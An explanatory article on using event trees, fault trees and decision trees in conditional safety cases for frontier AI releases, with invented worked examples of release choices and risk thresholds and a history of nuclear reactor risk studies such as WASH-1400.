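# Branching decision analysis in safety cases for frontier AI releases

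## Safety cases, conditional claims and probability trees

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants have had to write them since the 1960s, and the practice later spread to oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have tried to adapt it to frontier AI, the general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available. A frontier AI safety case usually concerns a release, meaning who may use the system and with which safeguards.

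Developers decide whether to release a frontier AI model without knowing whether its safeguards will hold or whether malicious users will try to misuse it. Engineers have long drawn uncertainties like these as trees, with a branch for each possible outcome and a probability on each branch. Branching decision analysis uses such trees to work out which release is safe under which findings.

### What a safety case contains and who writes it

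*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". The argument is a set of claims that, if true, together show that the system meets the objective. The evidence supports these claims and can include test results, expert consultations and reports from red-teamers (people who attack the system to find its weaknesses). The scope specifies where and for how long the argument holds.

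One illustrative sketch of a safety case covers a model open to anyone with a free online account. It aims to show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million a year. The developer would argue that the model could not do that much harm even if it tried, and would show this by testing it for a list of dangerous capabilities. The scope includes a margin for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training. Once the system exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

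This sketch, which Buhl and her co-authors offer only to show the format, leaves out a step. Passing a set of capability tests does not by itself yield a probability of harm such as one in ten million a year. Other industries use event and fault trees to connect test results to such a probability.

The organisation that creates the risk writes the safety case because, as Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases*, only the operator knows the installation well enough and a regulator can never be there all the time. The regulator challenges the analysis and, if the case is poor, prohibits the activity. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar process for AI. A writer sends the case to a red team, which either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker,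 who can also send it back. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues expected safety cases to be most useful, for the time being, inside companies. These internal cases would have much less legal force than the ones Wilkinson describes, because once a British regulator has accepted a safety case, running the facility in any other way is an offence.

### From reactors to AI

Accidents drove much of the early history of safety cases. A fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale in 1957 led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year requires every plant to have a licence, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety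 case.

An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and the Seveso disaster followed in Italy two years later. From 1984, British manufacturers with dangerous substances on site had to prepare written safety reports. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators submit a safety case for each of their installations (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

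Older regulation told operators what to install. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator shows how it will meet it, which suits technology that changes faster than the rules do. Writing the case can also expose faults. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator that, while preparing its case, noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent some £6 million fixing the problem. However, most of the evidence that safety cases work consists of stories like this. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and pointed to a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool of regulatory oversight.

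Safety cases can also go badly wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains that leaking fuel had met a hot pipe. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still devotes an appendix of its guidance, *Safety cases*, to the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case. The usual name for the problem is "paper safety", meaning that the file rubber-stamps what the organisation had already decided. ONR rewrote its guidance in 2026 partly to address this, and its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as a return to "practical, operational documents".

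Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024. Two groups of researchers proposed them, the AI Security Institute made them a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing severe risks. Feakins and his co-authors, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, think the AI versions leave out much of the original method. Engineers build a safety case from the first design decisions through to decommissioning, whereas the AI versions mostly argue, at the point of release, that testing has found nothing bad. Feakins and his co-authors argue that aeroplanes are safe to fly because of decisions made throughout their development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute acknowledged a more basic problem. They wrote that "we can't yet write full and correct safety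 cases", since nobody knew how to make the arguments robust.

### Conditional safety cases

A conditional safety case has a conclusion that holds only while named conditions hold, and it includes what follows if they fail. For example, the conclusion might be that a model is safe for vetted users while the monitoring works, with access withdrawn if the monitoring fails.

"Vetted users" limits the scope. "While the monitoring works" is the condition, and someone has to define in advance what counts as not working, such as two hours offline or too many misses in a weekly test. "Withdraw access" is the fallback, which is useful only if the developer can do it. A company can cut users off if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), so this safety case would provide no assurance for that kind of release.

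Regulated industries already use safety cases that hold only under stated conditions. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to state any limits on its validity, including time periods and assumptions, and to produce operating rules within which the plant must run. Operators normally review the whole case at least every ten years. If a review shows that the operator cannot justify operating for the full period ahead, ONR expects an adequate case for the time being and a plan for operating safely until a shutdown date.

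The closest match is in the Ministry of Defence's safety guidance. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of that guidance, covers projects that pass a milestone with some safety information still missing. The project may go ahead with "caveats", meaning limits on use. The official in charge has to consider how users will learn of the limits, how to enforce them, whether they create new hazards and whether several of them might interact badly. Limits on an AI release could interact badly too, since staff who trust the vetting may check the monitor's alerts less carefully. The guidance also calls for a planned process for removing the caveats, so that people do not let a temporary restriction lapse just because they are tired of it.

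### Five kinds of tree

One example illustrates all five. A developer offers a model to vetted users, but a malicious user passes the vetting and asks the model to write malware. The remaining safeguards are the model's training to refuse and a monitor that flags suspicious conversations so that staff can close the account.

An event tree starts from one event, here the request, and traces what could follow. The model refuses or complies. If it complies, the monitor flags the conversation or misses it. If the monitor flags it, staff close the account in time or too late. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, and a path from a source of danger to a harm is roughly what *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls a risk scenario.

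In a fault tree, unlike an event tree, the analyst starts with the bad outcome, such as "the user obtains working malware", and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Logic gates show how the causes combine. At an AND gate, every cause below must occur, such as the model complying and the account staying open long enough. At an OR gate, one cause is enough, so the account might stay open either because the monitor missed the conversation or because staff were slow. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report. The two methods work well together because a fault tree can supply the probability at one fork of an event tree.

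A decision tree includes choices as well as chance events. Before any request arrives, the developer can release the model to everyone, to vetted users or to nobody, and each option leads to a set of chance branches. The choices have no probabilities because the developer picks one. Decisions about how much risk to accept and whether to run another test first also belong in the decision tree.

A scenario tree maps possible futures. For example, a rival might publish the weights of an equally capable model within a year, or it might not. If it does, malware writers may switch to that model or keep using their current one. Some analysts assign probabilities to these branches, while others use the tree only to make sure they have a plan for each future.

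An argument tree looks much the same on paper and means something else. At the top stands a claim: "release to vetted users does not create an unacceptable malware risk". Below it come sub-claims, such as "the model refuses nearly all malware requests" and "the monitor catches most of the rest", and below those the evidence, such as red-team logs. The links mean "supports", where those of an event tree mean "happens next". Nobody can get a probability of harm by multiplying down an argument tree in the way that works for an event tree. Being 90% confident that a test was sound is a different thing from a 90% chance that an attack fails. (Argument trees have notations and confidence methods of their own.)

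### Multiplying along paths, adding across them

Trees that carry probabilities all run on two rules. Probabilities multiply along a path, with each one conditional on the steps before it. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that the model complies with 10% of malicious requests, and that the monitor misses 20% of the conversations in which the model has complied. Then, reading the upright bar as "given that":

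P(complies and missed) = P(complies) × P(missed | complies) = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

Mistakes tend to occur in the condition, the part after the bar. The monitor might miss only 5% of malicious conversations overall. But the requests that get past the model's refusals are probably the well-disguised ones, and a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the monitor. An analyst who used 5% would get an answer of 0.5%, a quarter of the correct figure. When a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *Event Trees*, a chapter of guidance from the Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that runs many of the country's large dams, contains a related warning about erosion inside an embankment. Anyone estimating the chance that the erosion continues must assume that a flaw exists and that erosion has begun, however unlikely both were.

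The probabilities of separate paths to the same outcome add. The malicious user also succeeds if the monitor flags the conversation and staff close the account too late. Say that happens with 5% of flagged conversations. The whole tree then has four paths:

| Path | Calculation | Probability | User gets malware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 0.90 | 0.900 | No |
| Model complies, monitor misses | 0.10 × 0.20 | 0.020 | Yes |
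| Model complies, monitor flags, staff too late | 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.05 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Model complies, monitor flags, staff in time | 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.95 | 0.076 | No |

Two paths end in malware, and together they come to 0.024, or 2.4% of attempts.

### What a valid tree needs

The branches at each fork must exclude one another and cover every possibility. Otherwise the sum may count some cases twice or be too small because it leaves some out. If the branches meet both requirements, their probabilities add up to 1, and the Bureau of Reclamation recommends checking the figures against that total.

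It is a weak check against omissions, though. The four paths above total exactly 1, but the fork "refuses or complies" omits a half-answer that the user finishes alone. Analysts can add a residual branch for everything they did not list, but they have to estimate its probability by judgement because nobody has worked out what it contains. The Bureau lets analysts drop branches that hardly affect the result, but cautions that dropping too many understates the risk. It also cautions against adding branches to obtain a lower estimate. Describing the same dam failure in six steps at 50% each gives a probability of 1.6%, while describing it in ten steps at 50% each gives 0.1%.

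The probabilities must also refer to a fixed period. The 2.4% above is per attempt, while the objective in the AI safety case sketched earlier was per year. Dam engineers convert at the start of the tree by using the yearly probability of a flood of a given size. For the malware case, the developer needs the number of attempts per year. With 50 attempts, the expected number of successes is 50 × 0.024 = 1.2, which is too large to be a probability. The addition rule does not apply because one attempt's success does not exclude another's. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in the year would be 1 − 0.976⁵⁰, or about 70%. They probably would not be independent, because a user who finds a disguise that works can reuse it or post it online.

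### No settled standard

Analysts build branching safety cases from several traditions, and there is no settled standard for combining the parts. "Branching decision analysis" is a description, not the name of an established method. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) distinguish risk models from safety cases. They describe a risk model as laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and severe the harm is, and a safety case as an argument for a conclusion. They want risk models to inform safety cases, and they object to using a safety case as a substitute for a risk model. They find that current AI practice rarely connects capability tests, safety cases and partial estimates.

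Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues identify at least five research traditions behind AI risk modelling, including reactor safety, cybersecurity and the study of intolerable risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which methods qualify. They also doubt that reactor safety methods will transfer to AI without heavy adaptation. Those methods assume that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail before it runs, which is reasonable for a machine with known components but not for a model that the public can ask to do almost anything.

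## A worked release decision with three options and one test

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has finished a model and can release it to everyone, release it to vetted users, or hold it back. The developer estimates a 0.2 probability that the model materially helps attackers. If it does, the safeguards fail with probability 0.1 under general release and 0.02 under vetted release. A failure leads to a severe event within a year with probability 0.05.

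The developer also needs a definition of "severe" and a risk threshold, which is the highest probability of a stated harm that the decision-maker will accept. It could borrow the definition from SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law covers risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The risk threshold here is 1 in 2,000 a year, or 0.0005.

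| Option | Calculation | Risk in the year | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | No |
| Vetted release | 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.0002 (1 in 5,000) | Yes |
| Hold back | none | 0 | Yes |

So the developer can release to vetted users but not to everyone.

This tree simplifies a real release decision. It treats a model that doesn't help attackers as harmless and a withheld model as risk-free, although someone could still steal it. It also keeps the 0.05 fixed, although attackers may react to the release. In practice, experts would have to supply most of the numbers.

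### Running a test first

Before choosing, the developer can test the model for the dangerous capability. The test detects the capability 90% of the time when the model has it and clears a model without it 80% of the time.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one. Of these, 200 would help attackers, and the test flags 180 of them and misses 20. The other 800 are harmless, and the test clears 640 and wrongly flags 160. That makes 660 negative results, a probability of 0.66, and only 20 of those models are dangerous. In symbols:

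P(capable | negative) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.66 ≈ 0.03

P(capable | positive) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

After a positive result, the model is about as likely to be harmless as dangerous. The test usually classifies harmless models correctly, but they outnumber dangerous ones four to one, so they produce nearly as many positives.

The developer now puts the new figure in place of the original 0.2 and multiplies again:

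| Test result | Chance of capability | Risk of general release | Risk of vetted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.20 | 0.001 (fails) | 0.0002 (passes) |
| Negative | 0.03 | 0.00015, or 1 in 6,600 (passes) | 0.00003 (passes) |
| Positive | 0.53 | 0.0026 (fails) | 0.00053 (narrowly fails) |

The test can change which models the developer releases, but it does not make any model safer. Averaged over both results, general release still carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. Suppose the developer plans to release to everyone after a negative result and to hold the model back after a positive one. The chance of a negative result is 0.66, and general release after one carries a risk of 0.00015. Before the test, the plan therefore carries a risk of 0.66 × 0.00015, or about 1 in 10,000. This is half the risk of releasing to vetted users without testing, and everyone gets the model about two times in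 three.

### The conditional safety case

The table contains most of a conditional safety case. The case supports release to vetted users if there is no test result, general release if the result is negative, and neither if it is positive. After a positive result, the developer withholds the model until better safeguards or further evidence lower the risk.

The case also needs conditions on the other numbers, which the developer can calculate from the tree. After a negative result, general release stays within the threshold as long as the safeguards' chance of failing is below 0.33. The developer can record that limit in advance. If red-teamers or incident reports later push the estimate above it, the developer restricts access to vetted users again, which is possible only if it has not published the weights. The result applies only to the tested model, so further training requires a new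 test.

If the developer followed a positive result with a different, equally accurate test that came back negative, the chance of capability would fall to about 0.12. Vetted release would then pass comfortably and general release would still fail, at about 0.0006. The calculation assumes the two tests err independently, which is doubtful if both rely on the same prompts or the same kind of task. A developer that kept testing until it got a negative and reported only that result would be cheating.

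The test's accuracy is an estimate, often based on few trials. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose extra safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. If a model succeeds in 2 runs out of 10, its true success rate could be from about 3% to 56%. They therefore want developers to fix the number of runs in advance and report the whole range. In the invented example, a negative result would still be enough for general release if the test caught only 65% of dangerous models instead of 90%.

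### What the test is worth

Tests cost money and delay the release. The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the developer runs the test before choosing. To calculate it, the developer has to put benefits and harms on one scale. In this example, general release has a benefit of 10, vetted release 4 and holding back 0, and a severe event has a harm of 10,000.

Without the test, general release is worth 10 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 0, vetted release is worth 4 − 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2, and holding back is worth 0. Vetted release is therefore the best choice.

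With the test, the developer chooses after seeing the result. After a negative, general release is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, well ahead of vetted release at 3.7. After a positive, general release is worth about −16.5 and vetted release about −1.3, so holding back at 0 is best. The expected result is:

0.66 × 8.5 + 0.34 × 0 ≈ 5.6

The value of information is 5.6 − 2 = 3.6, so the developer should run the test if its cost, including delay, is less than 3.6. A perfect test would be worth 6, because the developer could release all the harmless models to everyone and hold back all the dangerous ones.

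A test is worth something only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the company ignores nine-tenths of the harm because other people would bear it, and so counts the loss as 1,000. General release is then its best option without the test and after either result. The test is therefore worth nothing to the company, although it is worth 3.6 to everyone taken together.

The benefit estimates are probably the least reliable numbers here. In *Risk Tiers*, an Oxford memo based on a meeting of experts, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) think that risk managers should consider what society loses when a developer holds a model back. But they find benefits even harder to measure than risks. Nobody can say how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, or how to weigh economic growth against deaths in a terrorist attack. Until measurement improves, they would concentrate on harm.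 In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe decision trees and cost-benefit analysis as largely untested for frontier AI. They add that cost-benefit analysis suits safety-critical decisions poorly when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to measure.

### Break-even points

A developer may be unable to say whether the chance of capability is 0.15 or 0.25. Break-even analysis works backwards from the threshold to find the value at which the decision changes. For general release:

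p × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so p = 0.1

General release passes if the chance that the model has the capability is below 0.1 and fails if it is above. The developer no longer needs an exact figure, only good reason to think the chance is above or below 0.1. For vetted release, the break-even point is 0.5.

The decision after a negative result depends little on the developer's starting estimate. A negative result lowers the chance from 0.2 to 0.03, far below the 0.1 limit for general release, and the chance would still fall below that limit if the developer had started from 0.45. The decision after a positive result is more sensitive to the starting estimate, since 0.53 is only just above the 0.5 limit for vetted release. If the developer had started from 0.18, vetted release would have been acceptable after a positive result, and no expert can reliably tell a chance of 0.18 from one of 0.2.

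Maximising expected value gives different cut-offs from the threshold. On the invented values, general release is worth more than vetted release when the chance of capability is below 0.15, and vetted release is worth more than holding back when that chance is below 0.4. A developer that maximised expected value would therefore release the model to everyone at 0.12, which the threshold forbids, and hold it back at 0.45, where the threshold allows release to vetted users.

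### A branch for a flawed analysis

So far the calculation assumes that the tree is right. The developer might have left out a way of causing harm, or misunderstood what the test measures. Say there is a 2% chance that the analysis is flawed, and that if it is, the true risk of general release is 0.02. After a negative result the risk becomes:

0.98 × 0.00015 + 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00015 + 0.0004 = 0.00055

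This is above 0.0005, so general release now fails even after a negative result. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. If the same 0.02 applied to vetted release, which is a pessimistic assumption, that option would pass after a negative result, at about 0.00043, but fail without a test, at about 0.0006. The conditional safety case therefore now supports vetted release after a negative result and no release otherwise.

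Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the general argument about physics experiments that some people feared could destroy the Earth. When a report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the figure holds only if the report's own argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

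The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

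One in a thousand is not a high estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all of them got the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Sometimes the theory is wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. Sometimes the model leaves something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 overlooked a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. People also make mistakes in calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

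Their test cases are two particle accelerators. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the yearly risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk. The analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Two researchers noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was under one in a trillion a year, so the original analysis had not understated the risk, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

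*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to support such a number.

When the calculated risk is already close to zero, correcting a mistake can raise it much more than lower it. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake could just as easily mean the risk is lower than calculated. In the invented example, the extra branch likewise multiplies the risk of general release by 3.6 after a negative result, but by only about 1.1 after a positive one, where the risk was already high.

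The argument might also seem to prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The reply is that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't work for a model whose misuse has a plausible route to harm. A similar worry, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a big enough imagined disaster could justify forbidding anything, however unlikely the disaster is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses this worry for AI because the probabilities people put forward are far from tiny.

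The main weakness is that somebody has to make up the numbers for the extra branch. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. In the invented example, general release passes with a 1.7% chance of a flaw and fails with a 2% chance, and nobody can measure the difference. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a developer needed 99.3% confidence in each part, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. By the same arithmetic, a 2% chance of a flaw requires about 99.7% confidence in each part, so the 2% in the example is, if anything, too low.

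The extra branch is still useful for deciding where the developer should spend effort. A perfect test would not reduce the 0.0004. A second team that found and fixed half of the possible flaws would halve it, and general release after a negative result would then pass at about 0.00035. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of independent checking, along with a "red" team that tries to show that the risk is real. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, suggests a similar way to handle leftover doubt, combining a firm judgment about the 99% the analyst is sure of with a deliberately cautious one about the other 1%.

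### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

The example took 1 in 2,000 as given. Other industries have had to choose such numbers, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys them. American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

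For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits.

By those standards, 1 in 2,000 is very lax. A stricter limit would also make the flawed-analysis branch far more important. If the true risk is 0.02 when the analysis is wrong, the developer could meet a limit of one in a million only if the chance of a wrong analysis were less than 1 in 20,000.

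Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, and it leaves out how likely harm is. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that this was still the norm, and Jackson and colleagues complain that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for it.

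Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those from day to day. The break-even calculation above did this on a small scale. It converted a limit on harm, 1 in 2,000, into a limit of 0.1 on the chance of a dangerous capability, which a test can help estimate.

The answer also depends on who gets access. Anterola and colleagues estimated the yearly harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks under different kinds of release. Under their central estimates, keeping the added harm from the most advanced models below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. Vetting in the invented example cuts the risk only to a fifth. Anterola and colleagues stress that their figures are their own illustrative guesses and that their proposed trigger is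 "not a standalone release rule".

### Why a threshold should inform the decision

A firm threshold commits a company to a limit before it sees the risk estimate. If the company picks the limit afterwards, it can always decide that the estimate is fine. Defining the limit in terms of harm also lets regulators compare cyberattacks with biological weapons, and leaves companies free to find cheaper ways of meeting it. Koessler and colleagues accept these arguments for firm thresholds, but recommend that thresholds inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve.

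Their main reason is that the estimates are too unreliable. There is little data from past incidents, and nobody understands well how the models work or why they fail. A strict rule would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. In the invented example, lowering the starting chance from 0.2 to 0.18 would be enough to permit vetted release after a positive result, and lowering the chance of a flaw from 2% to 1.7% would be enough to permit general release after a negative one. Both changes would look reasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, so that no one person can control the total.

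The developer in the example has little alternative to using numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is just one of the options. The developer has to decide what to do with the model, and holding it back is also a choice with downsides.

A threshold that only informs decisions could easily be ignored. To prevent this, Koessler and colleagues propose that crossing it should trigger specific duties. The company might have to notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto, or pay for deeper testing by outsiders. This seems about right for general release at 0.00055 against a limit of 0.0005. The gap is much smaller than the uncertainty, so a second review makes more sense than an automatic ban or no action. General release before any test, at double the limit, would need a much stronger justification.

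Caputo and colleagues are stricter. They want developers to sort models into tiers by expected harm, fix the response to each tier in advance, and withhold any model whose risk they cannot reduce to an acceptable level. To allow for measurement error, they add a safety buffer that grows with the severity of the risk. The EU's code of practice also requires a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say companies often leave out. In the example, the flawed-analysis branch works much like a buffer because it uses up 0.0004 of the 0.0005, leaving only 0.0001 for all the risks the developer analysed.

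A limit on each release also does little to limit the total risk. The 1 in 2,000 limit applies to marginal risk, the risk that this release adds to what would exist without it. Ten such releases in a year, each just within the limit, would together add a risk of about 1 in 200. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which every company compares its model with those already available and the overall risk rises unnoticed. No single developer can fix this with its own decision tree. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the thresholds, since they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when other people bear the harm.

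## Event trees for reactor accidents and for attackers who adapt

The release decision above used invented numbers. Nuclear engineers were the first to fill in a large tree with real numbers, and they had to estimate the chance of an accident that had not yet happened. By 1975 the United States had about 50 commercial reactors with a combined total of about 200 years of operation, and no reactor's fuel had melted.

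Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster had gone badly. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a statistician at the Hanford plutonium reactors who proposed in 1953 to break a disaster into a chain of small faults and combine their probabilities. Within a year his company, General Electric, realised it could not produce realistic figures for accidents, though it kept studying how often individual parts and systems failed. In the 1960s a contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, and the Atomic Energy Commission sensibly ignored the estimate. Stephen Hanauer, the official who recruited the engineer Norman Rasmussen to try again in 1972, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The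 Reactor Safety Study*.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took Rasmussen's team of 60 three years and about $4 million. The team adapted its main method from business analysts' decision trees, replacing the decisions with equipment that either works or fails.

### One accident, from power cut to release

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. One of the study's more important sequences starts when the plant loses grid power, which disables the normal way of removing heat. The plant then depends on backup pumps that feed water to the steam generators. If those fail too, the operators have about an hour to restore grid power before the core is lost.

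| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Running total per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power fails | 0.2 a year | 0.2 |
| Backup feedwater fails | 0.00015 | 30 in a million |
| Grid power stays off for more than about an hour | 0.2 | 6 in a million |
| Power returns too late to run the systems that trap radioactivity | 0.5 | 3 in a million |
| Pressure bursts the containment building | 0.6 | about 2 in a million |

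The second row depends heavily on the first. With grid power available, the backup feedwater system would fail with probability 0.00004. Without it, some of the pumps need the emergency diesel generators, and at this plant two reactors shared one of the diesels, which could serve only one reactor at a time. An analyst who used the ordinary failure rate would have underestimated the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of almost four.

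Dependencies can also make a tree smaller. The study's teaching example starts with a burst pipe and branches in turn on whether electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity and the containment building work. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 paths. If the power fails, nothing else can run, so all the paths where it fails collapse into one.

### Where the branch probabilities came from

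Nobody had records of a whole safety system failing, because such systems had rarely been needed. The team therefore drew a fault tree for almost every major system in its event trees, breaking the system down into parts that had failure records.

A reactor's safety systems run on alternating current, and the controls that switch it on need direct current. Losing either one cuts power to the safety systems (an OR gate), so if each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail (an AND gate). The analyst keeps breaking down each failure into its causes until they are all events that people have counted, such as a pump failing to start or an operator opening the wrong valve.

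Most of the failure counts came from coal and oil power stations and chemical works, because reactors had run for too few years. Specialists raised the failure rates for parts that would have to work in radiation and hot steam. The typical rate was uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, so the team ran simulations that drew each rate at random from its range to see how much the system's failure probability varied.

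The method depends a good deal on the analyst's judgment. Two analysts can draw quite different fault trees for the same system, and neither can prove that their tree includes every important way the system could fail.

### Common-cause failure

Multiplying at an AND gate is safe only if the failures are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has two backup pumps and each fails on 1% of the occasions when it has to start. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a mechanic who reassembles both pumps in the same wrong way:

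P(both fail) ≈ 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0006

That is six times the first answer. Adding a third pump would cut the risk to one in a million if the pumps failed independently. But if the same mechanic services all three, the third pump barely helps, and the risk stays at about 0.0005.

Rasmussen's team estimated the risk from earthquakes mostly by guessing how dependent the failures of safety systems were. A reactor has at least two safety systems that would both have to fail for an accident to occur, and an earthquake of the size the plant was designed for might disable each with probability 0.001. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be one in a million. If they always happened together, it would be one in a thousand. The team had no data to choose between these, so it took the geometric mean, about 3 in 100,000, and attached an uncertainty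 of a factor of 30 either way.

In one reactor, the search for shared causes found a serious accident risk. Two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of pipes that could not withstand it. Operators could not tell when one valve had failed, so the plant might keep running with only the other. If the second valve also failed, the water would wreck part of the emergency cooling and open a route out of the containment building. The team estimated the chance of this accident at 4 in a million per year, which made it a leading source of large radioactive releases. They calculated that testing the valves every month would make it about 20 times less likely.

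The study paid less attention to fires. The team had judged them unimportant until March 1975, when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The team then estimated that such fires added about a fifth to the chance of a core melt. The study also called tidal waves a negligible risk for American plants. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the emergency power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted.

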